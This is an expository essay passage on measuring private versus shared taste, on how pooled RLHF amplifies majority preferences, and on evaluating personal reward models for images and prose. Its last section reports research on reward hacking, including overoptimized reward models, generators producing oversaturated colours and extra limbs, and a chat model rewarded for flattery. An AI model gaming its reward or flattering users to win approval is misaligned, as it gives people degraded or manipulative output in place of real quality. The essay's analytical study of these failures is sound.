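| She would give every picture two more points | 88% | 27% |
| She clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs | 80% | 32% |
| Fog loses some of its appeal (1 off the liking score) | 73% | 12% |

Lapses move both results towards 50%, whereas if she comes to like fog less, she chooses the foggy picture less often in both pairs. With only the first pair, the organiser could easily mistake lapses for a change in taste. The organiser also needs several pairs because one person's choices are so noisy that reliably detecting a fall from 73% to 50% takes about 70 choices in each period, too many to get from one pair.

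Reference pairs can't detect a rise in liking that all the paintings share. If making 190 choices made her fonder of every painting by the same amount, her ratings would go up and her choices would stay the same, as they would if she had only become more generous with her marks. To tell greater fondness from more generous marking, the organiser can hold back a random half of the paintings and later pair them with the ones she has seen. If she has grown fonder of those she has seen, they should win more than half of the comparisons.

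## How much of taste is private, and what pooled training does to it

If the woman still picks the harbour over the portrait a year from now, her preference is stable, but it may not be personal. If nearly everyone prefers the harbour, a company could have predicted her choice without asking her anything. Stable liking consists of shared taste, which people have in common, and private taste, which is peculiar to one person. A model of her in particular is worth building only if her private taste is large enough to matter.

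### Agreeing with others and with oneself

Two people can disagree about a picture because their tastes differ or because one of them answered carelessly. To separate these causes, Hönekopp (2006) had people judge faces twice, a week apart, and compared how well they agreed with one another to how well they agreed with their own earlier judgments.

Suppose a group rates the same pictures twice. Any two people's ratings correlate at 0.30 on average, and one person's ratings from the two sessions correlate at 0.75. Two people have only shared taste in common, so shared taste accounts for 30% of the variation. One person's two sets of ratings reflect both her shared and her private taste, so these together account for 75%. That leaves 45% for private taste and 25% for noise. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private part of stable liking:

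beholder index = private / (private + shared) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

A second version of the index also counts some people's tendency to rate everything higher as private taste. That tendency doesn't affect pairwise choices, so the first version is the relevant one here. In both versions, anything that makes a person repeat her ratings without agreeing with others counts as private taste, so if she remembers her first ratings, her taste will look more private than it is.

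*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) provides a useful check because some of its questions had a factual answer. When students judged the gender of faces, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another's and at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings, which implies an index of about 0.09. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, which implies an index of about 0.40. Only ten students judged each trait, but the index was lower for the factual question, as one would expect.

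### From faces to abstract art

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them again a week later. Among the half who followed their own taste, the index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. The other half rated them as they thought people in general would. This lowered the index only to 0.68 and 0.27, and these women still disagreed consistently about which paintings people in general would like.

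Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic, makes the same data look nearly unanimous. It was 0.92 for the paintings, although the ratings of any two women typically correlated at only about 0.2. Kramer and colleagues explain that alpha rises with the number of raters, even if they agree no better. A high alpha means that the group's average is reliable, but most members may still have quite different tastes.

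Other studies also find that taste in art is mostly private. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes a study by Vessel and Rubin that used pairwise choices. Agreement between people was 46% for pictures of real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images. Each person's preferences matched well between the first and second halves of the session for both kinds of picture, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

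Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) then compared more kinds of image in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*. People agreed with each other most about faces, then landscapes, and much less about buildings and artworks, although each person was about equally consistent in every category. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), the pattern was similar when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. Vessel suggests that people value the same things in faces and landscapes because these have more bearing on everyday decisions than art does.

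Research on voices has given this explanation little support. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recorded 22 trained singers performing the same material in five styles and had 62 people rate the performances. They expected the most agreement about lullabies, the most natural kind of singing, and the least about opera. But people agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop, and their tastes were highly individual in every style.

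The twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, had far more participants, with 1,547 twins in its main sample. Differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These figures include generosity and are shares of all the variation, including noise, so they aren't beholder indices. The equivalent figures from Leder's study are about 60% for paintings and 36% for faces. In the twin study, the average correlation between two people's ratings across the three kinds of image was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people, so even someone with the same genes and childhood home is only a slightly better guide to a person's taste than a stranger is.

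The researchers dropped inconsistent people, which makes taste look steadier than it is, and this affected the results for abstract images most. The number of complete twin pairs fell from 773 to 649 for abstract images, a loss of 16%, but only to 752 for scenes. The results for abstract images, where taste looks most private, therefore leave out people with no firm likes among them. An earlier experiment on pop singing, which Bruder and colleagues used to plan theirs, applied the same rule.

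The index also depends on which items the researchers choose. In the small example above, adding some pictures that everybody hates might triple the shared variation and leave the private variation unchanged. The index would then fall from 0.60 to 0.33, even though nobody's taste had changed. It is therefore risky to apply a figure from one set of paintings to another, and riskier still to apply it to prose, which none of these studies covers.

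### Sixty readers and forty

Suppose that 60% of readers always prefer spare prose and 40% always prefer ornate. Developers pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them. Spare passages win 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry rule gives them a lead of 0.41 in liking score. That lead is accurate for the group, but the model applies it to every reader, including the 40% who always prefer ornate prose.

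The next stage of RLHF greatly enlarges this modest lead. Developers train the generating model to earn a high average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible trade-off gives

odds of spare prose after training = odds before training × exp(lead / β)

If the model originally wrote both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, so 98% of its prose will be spare. Even if it originally wrote ornate prose nine times in ten, about 87% will be spare. With an even starting mix, only a β of 1 would preserve the 60–40 split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the model would write almost no ornate prose.

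Better reward models won't solve this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without a KL penalty, when preferences split 51–49, the model learns to give only the majority's answer, even if the reward model represents the split perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse.

A model can lose variety even without pooling. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse follows from maximising expected reward. If a reader picks spare prose 60% of the time because she likes other kinds too, a model trained only on her choices will still write almost nothing but spare prose. With pooling, a reader can also lose the kind of prose she likes best because other people outvoted her.

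The winner may not be many people's favourite either. In the earlier example of three rectangles, the medium one beat each of the others by 60 to 40, although only twenty of the hundred people liked it best. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a generator trained on those choices would produce the medium rectangle 97% of the time.

### Evidence from trained models

Slocum and colleagues trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same result as RLHF without a separate reward model. They then asked it 100 times for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relative. In both stories they print, Dr. Amelia is caring for her ailing father. Making the model's word choices more random produced more variety but also strings of nonsense. Their own training method, which rewards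 variety separately from staying close to the original model, gave more varied stories with less loss of quality.

This is good evidence of lost variety, but weaker evidence that the majority's taste displaced a minority's. The training data were choices between chatbot answers, and it is unlikely that most of the people making them favored the name Amelia. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training can also turn near-indifference between options, such as two synonyms, into a fixed habit of choosing one.

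A reader who likes ornate prose could ask for it, but the request may not work if training has taught the model to favour another style. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. Usually they could no longer identify which answer matched the request. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of what they had lost and mostly preserved the new default.

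These were multiple-choice questions about values, and the main experiments always marked the same side as preferred, so the results don't show how far a 60–40 split in literary taste would shift a model. They also don't show whether a model loses a style as easily as a point of view. The formula for the odds applies to image generators trained the same way, but all the experiments above used text.

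### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Pooled choices also lose information about how much people care. Suppose sixty readers have liking scores 2 points higher for spare prose than for ornate prose, and forty have scores 6 points higher for ornate prose. The sixty choose spare prose 88% of the time and the forty almost never do, so spare prose wins 53% of all comparisons. Yet the average liking score is 1.2 points higher for ornate prose. The forty can't choose ornate prose more than 100% of the time, so most of the strength of their preference has no effect on the count.

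*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can recover the average liking from anonymous choices. Pooled training instead ranks each item by its Borda count, the share of its comparisons that it wins, which depends on what the developers happened to compare it with. In one example, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two answers is better. Increasing a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher, and collecting more data wouldn't change it back.

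Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward model as fitting a "mythical user", and calculate how badly real users could fare. They measure each user's satisfaction with an output from 0 to 1. If each user makes only one comparison, and would choose an output they rate 1 over one they rate 0 about 99% of the time, then every training method has a worst case in which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no alternative would beat more than half the time, has the best possible guarantee. For very consistent users, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as that guarantee.

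These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real groups of readers come to them. All of this work also assumes that a person who chooses more consistently cares more, and that one person's points are worth the same as another's. But someone can be consistent about a trivial preference, so the forty readers in the example may be easier to predict than the sixty without being any more upset when they don't get what they prefer.

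### Taste or noise

The example of sixty readers and forty assumed that everyone had a settled taste. The same 60–40 split could come from very different groups:

| What the readers are like | Two readers disagree | One reader contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose spare prose, 40% always choose ornate | 48% | 0% |
| Two-thirds prefer spare and one-third ornate, and each chooses her favourite 80% of the time | 48% | 32% |
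| 20% always choose spare, and the rest don't care and click at random | 48% | 40% |
| Every reader chooses spare prose 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |

If each reader answers once, these four groups produce the same data, however many readers there are. But they call for different responses, because many readers in the first group would benefit from a personal model, while no reader's preferences in the last group differ from the others'.

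Asking the same readers again distinguishes the groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that lasting disagreement is exactly twice the gap between the two columns of the table. This is the reasoning behind the beholder index, applied to a single pair. The gap is 48 points in the first group, 16 in the second, 8 in the third and zero in the last.

The third group shows why the gap isn't enough. Its 8 points come from a lasting difference between readers who like spare prose and readers who don't care, and nobody in the group prefers ornate prose. To detect this, Saravanan and colleagues would also let people say that they have no preference, and they prove that the two kinds of data together determine everything in their model. But the proof assumes that those answers are accurate, which the placebo pairs in food tests give good reason to doubt. It also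 assumes that readers don't remember their first answers and repeat them.

Developers may not need to repeat every pair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way choices can mix different groups' preferences so that they can't be separated again, and that three-way choices or other richer feedback is necessary. Recording who made each choice also helps. A reader who picks the more sparely written passage in 45 of 50 different pairs probably isn't clicking at random.

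### When pooling is the better choice

In the last group in the table, pooling is clearly right. Each answer matches the group's common preference only 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 readers will match it about 98% of the time. One reader would have to judge the same pair 101 times to give equally good evidence. Writing only spare prose would also suit each of these readers at least as well as writing only ornate prose. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving the majority extra weight can remove noise in this way, and their own method worked best when it stopped well short of matching the split in people's preferences.

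Matching the split wouldn't satisfy readers with settled tastes either. Suppose 60% of them always want spare prose, the rest always want ornate prose, and each gets a single passage. A model that writes only spare prose pleases 60% of them, while a model that writes spare prose 60% of the time pleases 52%. Variety becomes useful when a reader can choose among several drafts. With four drafts from the varied model, 87% of the readers who like ornate prose would get at least one ornate passage, and 97% of those who like spare prose would get at least one spare passage.

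A pooled model can also learn the taste people share. In Leder's study, shared taste made up 64% of stable liking for faces and 26% for abstract paintings. If liking follows a bell curve, a perfect pooled model would match a typical participant's settled preference between two randomly chosen faces 79% of the time, and between two abstract paintings 67% of the time. It could do so without any choices from that person. Shirali and colleagues add that a single model may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

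For a new user, the pooled score is a sensible first guess about faces and a poor but still useful one about abstract art. A personal reward model can keep that advantage by using other people's choices as well as the user's own, which show where her taste differs from theirs.

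## How well personal reward models predict one person

Suppose the woman has made thirty choices between pictures, and a company wants to predict her next one. To predict it better than the pooled model does, the company has to describe her taste with few enough numbers to estimate from thirty choices.

### A weight for each feature

Most methods use the scheme described earlier, with features that are the same for everyone, such as soft light or muted colour, and a personal weight for each one. If φ(x) is the list of features of picture x, and w_u is the list of weights for person u, her liking score is

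r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Developers can learn the features from many people's choices, so they need her own choices only to learn the weights.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) build such a model in *Personalize at Test Time*. A model that reads images checks 50,000 pictures for about 512 attributes of art style, composition, mood and the like. Nobody makes enough choices to determine 512 weights, so a small network compresses the attributes into 50 features. Another network learns to compute those features directly from a picture and its written prompt. The researchers then find the 50 weights that make a person's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry rule, with a penalty on large weights. Finally, they alternate between refitting everyone's weights and retraining the features. Unlike the weights in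 the earlier example, these can be negative, so the model can represent a dislike of muted colour directly.

Each feature still has only one weight per person. If the woman likes dim light on buildings and bright light on food, a single weight for brightness will be wrong for one or both. The model can capture both preferences only if one of its 50 features happens to distinguish bright food from bright buildings.

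### A vector from a handful of choices

Developers can train a second network, called an encoder, to infer a new person's weights from a few of her choices instead of fitting them from scratch. The encoder produces a user vector, a short list of numbers that summarises her taste. During training, developers give it some of each person's choices and adjust it until the resulting vectors help predict that person's other choices. It can then produce a vector for a new user almost instantly.

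Lee and colleagues use an encoder that also estimates its own uncertainty, an approach known as variational inference. For each choice, the encoder estimates every number in the vector and gives each estimate a variance. It then combines the estimates across choices, giving more weight to those with less variance. If one choice gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4 with a variance of 0.8. The model then compares the result with a set of typical patterns of preference, also learned from everyone, and derives her weights from how close she is to each.

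When choices are combined this way, the variance falls with every choice added, whether or not the choices agree. If the two choices had suggested −3 and 3, the combined variance would still be 0.8. This is odd, because Lee and colleagues motivate their method with a user whose choices are spread over several styles, and about whom a model should be less certain.

Encoders can also fail by giving nearly everyone the same vector, which turns the personal model back into a pooled one. To prevent this, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs each person with an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse of every choice. The opposite's vector should be the mirror image of the person's, and the method uses this relationship to guide the encoder. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the problem and improved predictions.

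### Updating without forgetting the doubt

Bayesian updating tracks uncertainty more directly. The analyst starts with a prior, an estimate of how plausible each possible set of weights is, and revises it after each choice.

Suppose the woman's weight for one feature, soft light, is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely. She sees two pictures that differ by 2 on this feature and picks the one with softer light. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the probability of that choice under each weight. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the updated plausibilities.

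| Weight for soft light | Chance of picking the softer picture | Before | After one such choice | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 24% |
| 1 | 88% | 33% | 59% | 75% |

After one choice, a method that kept only the best single estimate would settle on a weight of 1 and predict an 88% chance that she will pick the softer picture in the next such pair. Averaging over all three possible weights gives 69%, which is more sensible after only one choice. If her second choice goes the other way, the plausibilities of the three weights become 23%, 54% and 23%, and indifference to soft light becomes the most plausible explanation. A pair with equally soft light gives no information about this weight, because all three weights give the same prediction.

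Real models have too many weights for an analyst to list every combination, so the analyst samples plausible ones instead. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Missing Coefficients* with a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging. They start with 16 to 29 copies of a language model, each trained to do well on one quality of a summary, caption or story. They infer how much a person cares about each quality from her choices between outputs, then use the average of the plausible weights to blend the copies into one model for her.

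### Results on real people

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* describes the PAMELA system and reports the largest test on AI-generated images with many ratings per picture. About 200 people gave 70,000 ratings to some 5,000 images. The researchers gave the trained system 15 ratings from each of 27 new people and tested whether it could predict which of two other images each person had rated higher. It was right 66.3% of the time. The best general model, HPSv3, was right 64.3% of the time with no information about the person.

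The two-point gain is small and may overstate how much PAMELA learned about individual taste. PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same project, while HPSv3 was not. This probably didn't matter much, since without personal information PAMELA was only slightly better than HPSv3 at predicting average ratings. But PAMELA also received each person's age, gender and nationality, so some of the gain could come from tastes shared by people of the same age, for example. With 27 people, some of it could also be luck.

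PAMELA also learned from ratings, not pairwise choices. Each person rated the aesthetic quality of one image at a time on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". That isn't quite the same as rating how much they liked it, and the difference mattered a good deal in the photographs Goree, Khoo and Crandall studied. PAMELA's test pairs are reconstructed from the ratings, and any difference between two ratings, however small, counts as a preference. Leaving out pairs with similar ratings raised PAMELA's accuracy to nearly 80%, but HPSv3 improved almost as much, so most of the rise came from easier pairs.

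Pairs on which people disagree are a better test of whether a model has learned anything personal. PAMELA was right on 61.4% of such pairs for people in its training data, who had typically rated hundreds of images, and on 55.2% for new people. The researchers compare these figures with 50%, the score a general model would get if each side of every disagreement had equal numbers. But when ten people prefer one image and three prefer the other, a general model can score much higher by predicting the majority's choice for everyone. PAMELA may therefore have learned very little about what set the new people apart.

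Bai and colleagues report a much larger gain using actual choices. They studied 631 people from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of image pairs that other researchers had described as showing little distinctive about any one user. They held back 50 of each person's choices for testing and fitted that person's weights to the rest. Their model predicted 77.1% of the held-back choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had to share the same weights.

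This comparison is fairer than the one with HPSv3 because the two versions differ mainly in whether the weights are personal. Personal weights also helped without very long histories, adding at least 5.5 points for the 66 people with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from. With 3,300 test choices, that gain is too large to be chance.

This test may be easier than it looks. Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts and often make several choices in a row for the same prompt. If some of those choices went into the training set and others into the test set, the model could do well by learning what a user wanted from that prompt, and be less accurate on new prompts. Everyone in the test had also made at least 61 choices, and people who stay that long may choose more carefully than others. Nobody's choices are fully repeatable, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for either 66% or 77%, but without retests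 of these same people we can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

### Learning a photographic style

In both studies, the pictures could differ in subject as well as style. *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences*, from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, focuses on colour and tone. It collected about 70 choices from each of 767 users, who compared versions of the same scene by different retouchers, cameras or image generators. A person who took part on both a phone and a laptop counts as two users, because a file can look different on different screens.

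The researchers trained models to retouch a picture to a user's taste, and measured whether the result was closer in colour to the version she had preferred or the one she had rejected. In one setting, the results were only slightly closer to the preferred version, with an average colour difference of 4.9, compared with 5.7 from the rejected version, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible. Because this test measured closeness in colour, we can't compare its results with the accuracies above.

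Some of that movement may come from shared taste. One professional retoucher's versions won 69% of their comparisons and another's won 34%, so a model could get closer to most people's choices just by imitating the popular retoucher. The supplement to *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* illustrates personal taste with a user for whom a model darkened buildings and landscapes but brightened food. A single weight for brightness can't represent that kind of preference. But people in general especially liked brightened food, so the example may be less personal than it seems.

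Each person made all their choices in one session, which took 11.6 minutes on average. The researchers acknowledge that a person's style may take longer than that to observe and may change over time.

### Borrowing from other people

A model that relied only on a new user's first few choices would make wild guesses. Bai and colleagues therefore split each person's weights into two parts:

w_u = G + b_u

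G is the same for everyone, and b_u is how one person differs from it. A penalty keeps b_u small unless that person's choices give good evidence that it should be larger.

Suppose that people's weights for soft light average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two options in each pair differ by 1 on this feature. Five choices alone would typically leave an error of about 1 in the estimate of a person's weight. Combining that estimate with the group average gives a value about halfway between them, which cuts the typical error to about 0.5 for someone whose true weight is 1.

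The woman's true weight is −1, and only about one person in forty dislikes soft light as much. After one choice, the combined estimate will be around 0.7, so the model will offer her soft light. The estimate will be around 0 after five choices, −0.6 after twenty, and −0.9 after a hundred. During the first few choices, borrowing makes the predictions about her worse, although it improves them for most people. Average accuracy over all users will therefore rise, and a developer who looks only at the average won't notice that her predictions got worse.

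Learning G and b_u together improved accuracy modestly, by 1.1 points for people with about 20 to 30 choices and 0.7 for those with about 30 to 60. It didn't help people with the fewest choices, who should have gained most. The version that didn't learn them together also pulled people's weights towards a common set, so the experiment compares two ways of borrowing information from other people and doesn't show how badly the model would do without any.

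PAMELA represents a new user by blending the vectors of the five training users whose profiles are most like hers, instead of using the group average. The blend is itself an average, so if she dislikes soft light more than any of those five do, the model can't represent that, whatever ratings she gives. The pull towards the group in the G + b_u model fades as her choices accumulate, but in PAMELA the pull towards other users would persist as long as the system kept building her vector from theirs.

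The profile also depends on which images she happened to see. An image she rated poorly still counts towards it, but less than one she rated well. With only 15 images, two people with the same taste could easily be matched with different neighbours. This may be one reason PAMELA did much worse on disputed pairs for new people than for those it had trained on. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also represents a new user with little data as a combination of existing users' vectors, and reports better results than earlier methods given the same amount of history.

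A model can also include groups between the individual and the whole population. *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of three retouched versions of a portrait a person will prefer by adding up a score shared by everyone, an adjustment for her group and an adjustment for her alone. The fewer rankings she has given, the more it shrinks her personal adjustment. It predicted 72.8% of the pairwise preferences of people it hadn't trained on, compared with 58.1% for PickScore, the best of the general models.

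That gap of nearly 15 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the 25 volunteers ranked the portraits according to five aesthetic styles that the researchers had set, rather than their own tastes. The system could do well just by working out which style a volunteer was following. Real tastes don't come in five labelled groups, and an obvious grouping such as profession may not help much. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) collected 12,000 comparisons of interface designs from 20 professional designers and found substantial disagreement among them.

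### Why simulated people are easier

Accuracy is much higher when the users are simulated. Bai and colleagues created several sets of simulated users by assigning them weights on five known scores, including colourfulness and general aesthetic appeal. Given 100 choices per user, their method predicted 89% to 91% of the remaining choices.

These users differ from real people in ways that all make their choices easier to predict. As with the simulated users in the PreferThinker study, their taste has exactly the form the model assumes, here a weighted sum. The model also has all five scores that make up their taste. And they always choose the picture with the higher total, so they never make mistakes, get tired or change their minds.

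Noise alone can explain much of the gap. Suppose a model correctly identifies which picture the woman generally favours in 90% of pairs, but she picks that picture only 80% of the time. The model will match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of her choices. Equally good models could therefore score 90% on simulated users and in the seventies on real people. The lower score could also come from a model that has missed most of what real people care about, and we can't tell which from the simulation.

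Shen and colleagues tested Bayesian Pairwise Merging in simulation and reported 90% intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These results look promising for learning a person's taste from a few choices, but simulations can make a method look better than it is.

But the researchers drew the simulated users' weights from the method's own prior and their choices from its own model. Under those conditions, correctly calculated 90% Bayesian intervals must contain the true value about 90% of the time, whether there are a thousand comparisons or none, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation works. Ten comparisons seem to reveal little, because intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and accurate. Accuracy fell in some settings when the researchers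 altered the prior, and nobody knows the right prior for real people.

Shen and colleagues also simulated users in another way, by instructing language models to act as a certain sort of reader. These readers are harder to predict, since their choices don't have to follow any set of weights. After 100 choices each, they preferred the personalised model's output to an equal blend's in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Their training choices were still unusually consistent, because the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where they gave the same answer twice. The language model that played the readers also judged the results.

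Tracking uncertainty didn't make the output more popular. A version that fitted the weights without a prior usually won, and the Bayesian version was preferred only 28% of the time for radiology summaries. However, the Bayesian weights varied less between samples of the same reader's choices. In the only human test, one annotator, an author of the paper, judged outputs according to two written descriptions of readers. The annotator favoured the matching model each time, but was following instructions, as were the volunteers who ranked portraits.

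Simulations are still useful for ruling out methods. If a method can't recover a simple taste from noiseless choices, there is no reason to expect it to work on people.

### Midjourney's personalisation

Midjourney offers a system of this kind to ordinary customers. According to the version 6 documentation, a separate setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly a user's profile affects the picture, with 100 as the default. Users can now also keep several profiles, or upload images they like to a "moodboard" instead of ranking anything. Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that a general profile from version 7 works with version 8.2, so profiles can outlast the model they were made for.

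Midjourney's documentation explains how to use its personalization feature, but not how the feature works or how accurately it predicts a user's choices. Midjourney says its newer scrolling interface "should be" more accurate, but gives no figures.

In *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), the developers of niji・journey, an anime image generator from Midjourney and Spellbrush, set a minimum of 200 ranked pairs and urge users to skip any pair in which they like neither picture. Skipping partly makes up for a limit of pairwise choices, which don't show whether a user likes the picture she chose. But skipping too much leaves gaps, and the developers warn that a user who rates only pictures of women will get a profile that produces poor pictures of men.

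They also describe two informal tests. In one, people picked their favourites from a shuffled stack of images made with different participants' profiles. Many of the images looked dubious to the developer who ran the test, but the people whose profiles produced them always picked them. This is the right sort of test because it measures whether people prefer images made with their own profile to images made with other people's. It's hard to say how strong the result is without knowing how many people took part or how many images they saw.

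The other test was accidental. The developers asked ten people for about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. Two people hadn't shown up, so the organiser had done all three sets of ratings himself. This is striking evidence that a profile can be repeatable, at least at 10,000 ratings, fifty times the minimum now required. But the evidence comes from one person, who may well have used a simple rule to get through 30,000 pairs.

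The writer Gwern felt that he gained very little from ranking pictures for Midjourney beyond about 400 ratings. He complained that many of the images were meaningless or malformed, and suspected that the company might be choosing them for its own rankings rather than to improve his profile. If he is right, the number of ratings is a poor guide to how much the system has learned about a user's taste. A choice between two malformed pictures may show only which one is less broken, and leave the weights for light, colour and subject unchanged.

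## What happens when a system optimises for the learned taste

A company that can predict the woman's choices will want to use the predictions to make pictures for her. It can show her the highest-scoring of many candidates (best-of-N sampling) or train the generator on the scores, as in RLHF. A model that predicts her choices between ordinary pictures well can still work badly for these purposes, because a picture can score highly either because it suits her or because the model overrates it.

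### Selecting the errors

Suppose two new pictures both deserve a liking score of 1. One is a harbour much like those she has already judged, and the model gives it 1.1. The other, a lighthouse made of glass, is unlike anything she has judged, and the model gives it 1.9. The system shows her the lighthouse and predicts that she would choose it over the harbour 69% of the time, but she would choose it half the time. If the model had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction, the lighthouse would have scored 0.1 and she would never have seen it. The pictures she sees therefore tend to be ones the model overrates.

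She loses nothing in this example, since she likes both pictures equally. But suppose she likes strange pictures one point less than familiar ones, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 for familiar pictures and 1 for strange ones. Given one of each, the model ranks them correctly 84% of the time, which would look good in a test. Given 32 of each, it gives the top score to a strange picture about 93% of the time, because it only has to overrate one of the 32 by enough, so on average she would like its top choice less than a picture drawn at random.

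Selection does less harm if the errors are the same size for every picture and unrelated to her liking. With bell curves throughout,

expected true lead = predicted lead × (variance of liking) / (variance of liking + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's predicted lead over the average picture is real. The winner is worse than predicted but still better than average, and pictures with higher scores are always better on average.

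Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that real reward models don't behave so well. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model played the part of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then selected or trained for outputs that scored highly on the small models, and checked them with the large one. At first the large model's scores rose too, but with more optimisation they fell. For best-of-N sampling, the results followed

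true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the generator's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. Best-of-N moves the outputs fairly little, since d is about 1.8 for N = 64 and only 3.2 for N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move the generator much further.

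With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models barely beat chance. Few people will make that many choices, which is another reason for personal models to use features learned from other people. The stand-in judge, like other simulated users, was easier to learn from than a person.

### Saturated colours and extra limbs

More recent work on images has found the same problem, usually called reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several reward models. HPS, which is related to the HPSv3 model that PAMELA was compared with, pushed the generator towards vivid, oversaturated colours. Every reward they tried led to structural mistakes such as duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body merged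 with a bear's head.

They then gave the reward models 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one flawed one. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the best existing model did so in 68%. On a separate benchmark, however, the generator trained on HPS scored higher than the untrained one for both realism and beauty. The training therefore improved the pictures in some respects but did not reliably penalise this kind of flaw.

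*DiT-Reward* (2026) compared two reward models trained on the same human choices. Optimising for either one eventually produced stiff, front-facing figures and invented details, but the two models also had different biases. Some of what a system presents as people's taste must therefore come from the design of the reward model.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that a personal reward model is more at risk from optimisation than a general one, because it learns from a small and possibly narrow set of one user's choices. That is plausible, but the best evidence on personalised text is more encouraging. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a language model write up to 64 candidates for each request and measured how closely the selected one matched the words the user had written. When general reward models chose the candidate, a larger pool mostly gave no improvement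 or made the selection worse. The match kept improving up to 64 candidates when the choice was made by a small model trained to recognise each user's writing.

The small model was trained on pools from the same generator, so few candidates would have been as unlike its training data as the glass lighthouse. The study also measured resemblance to the user's own writing, which is an imperfect measure of taste because many people enjoy prose they would never write.

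*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) cites a finding that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to optimise against, because its scores differ too little to guide training.

Some developers respond by limiting how hard they optimise. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose users tended to click "thumbs up" at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict those clicks therefore rewarded flattery. The developers stopped training on it directly and used it only to help choose among candidates. They also kept the new version's win rate, as judged by reward models, below 70%.

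### People preferred pictures made for them

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* has the best evidence that optimising for a personal score can work. In each round, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator turned them into pictures, and PAMELA scored the pictures for one person. The highest-scoring prompt guided the next round, for up to five rounds. The researchers repeated the process with two general models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, in place of PAMELA.

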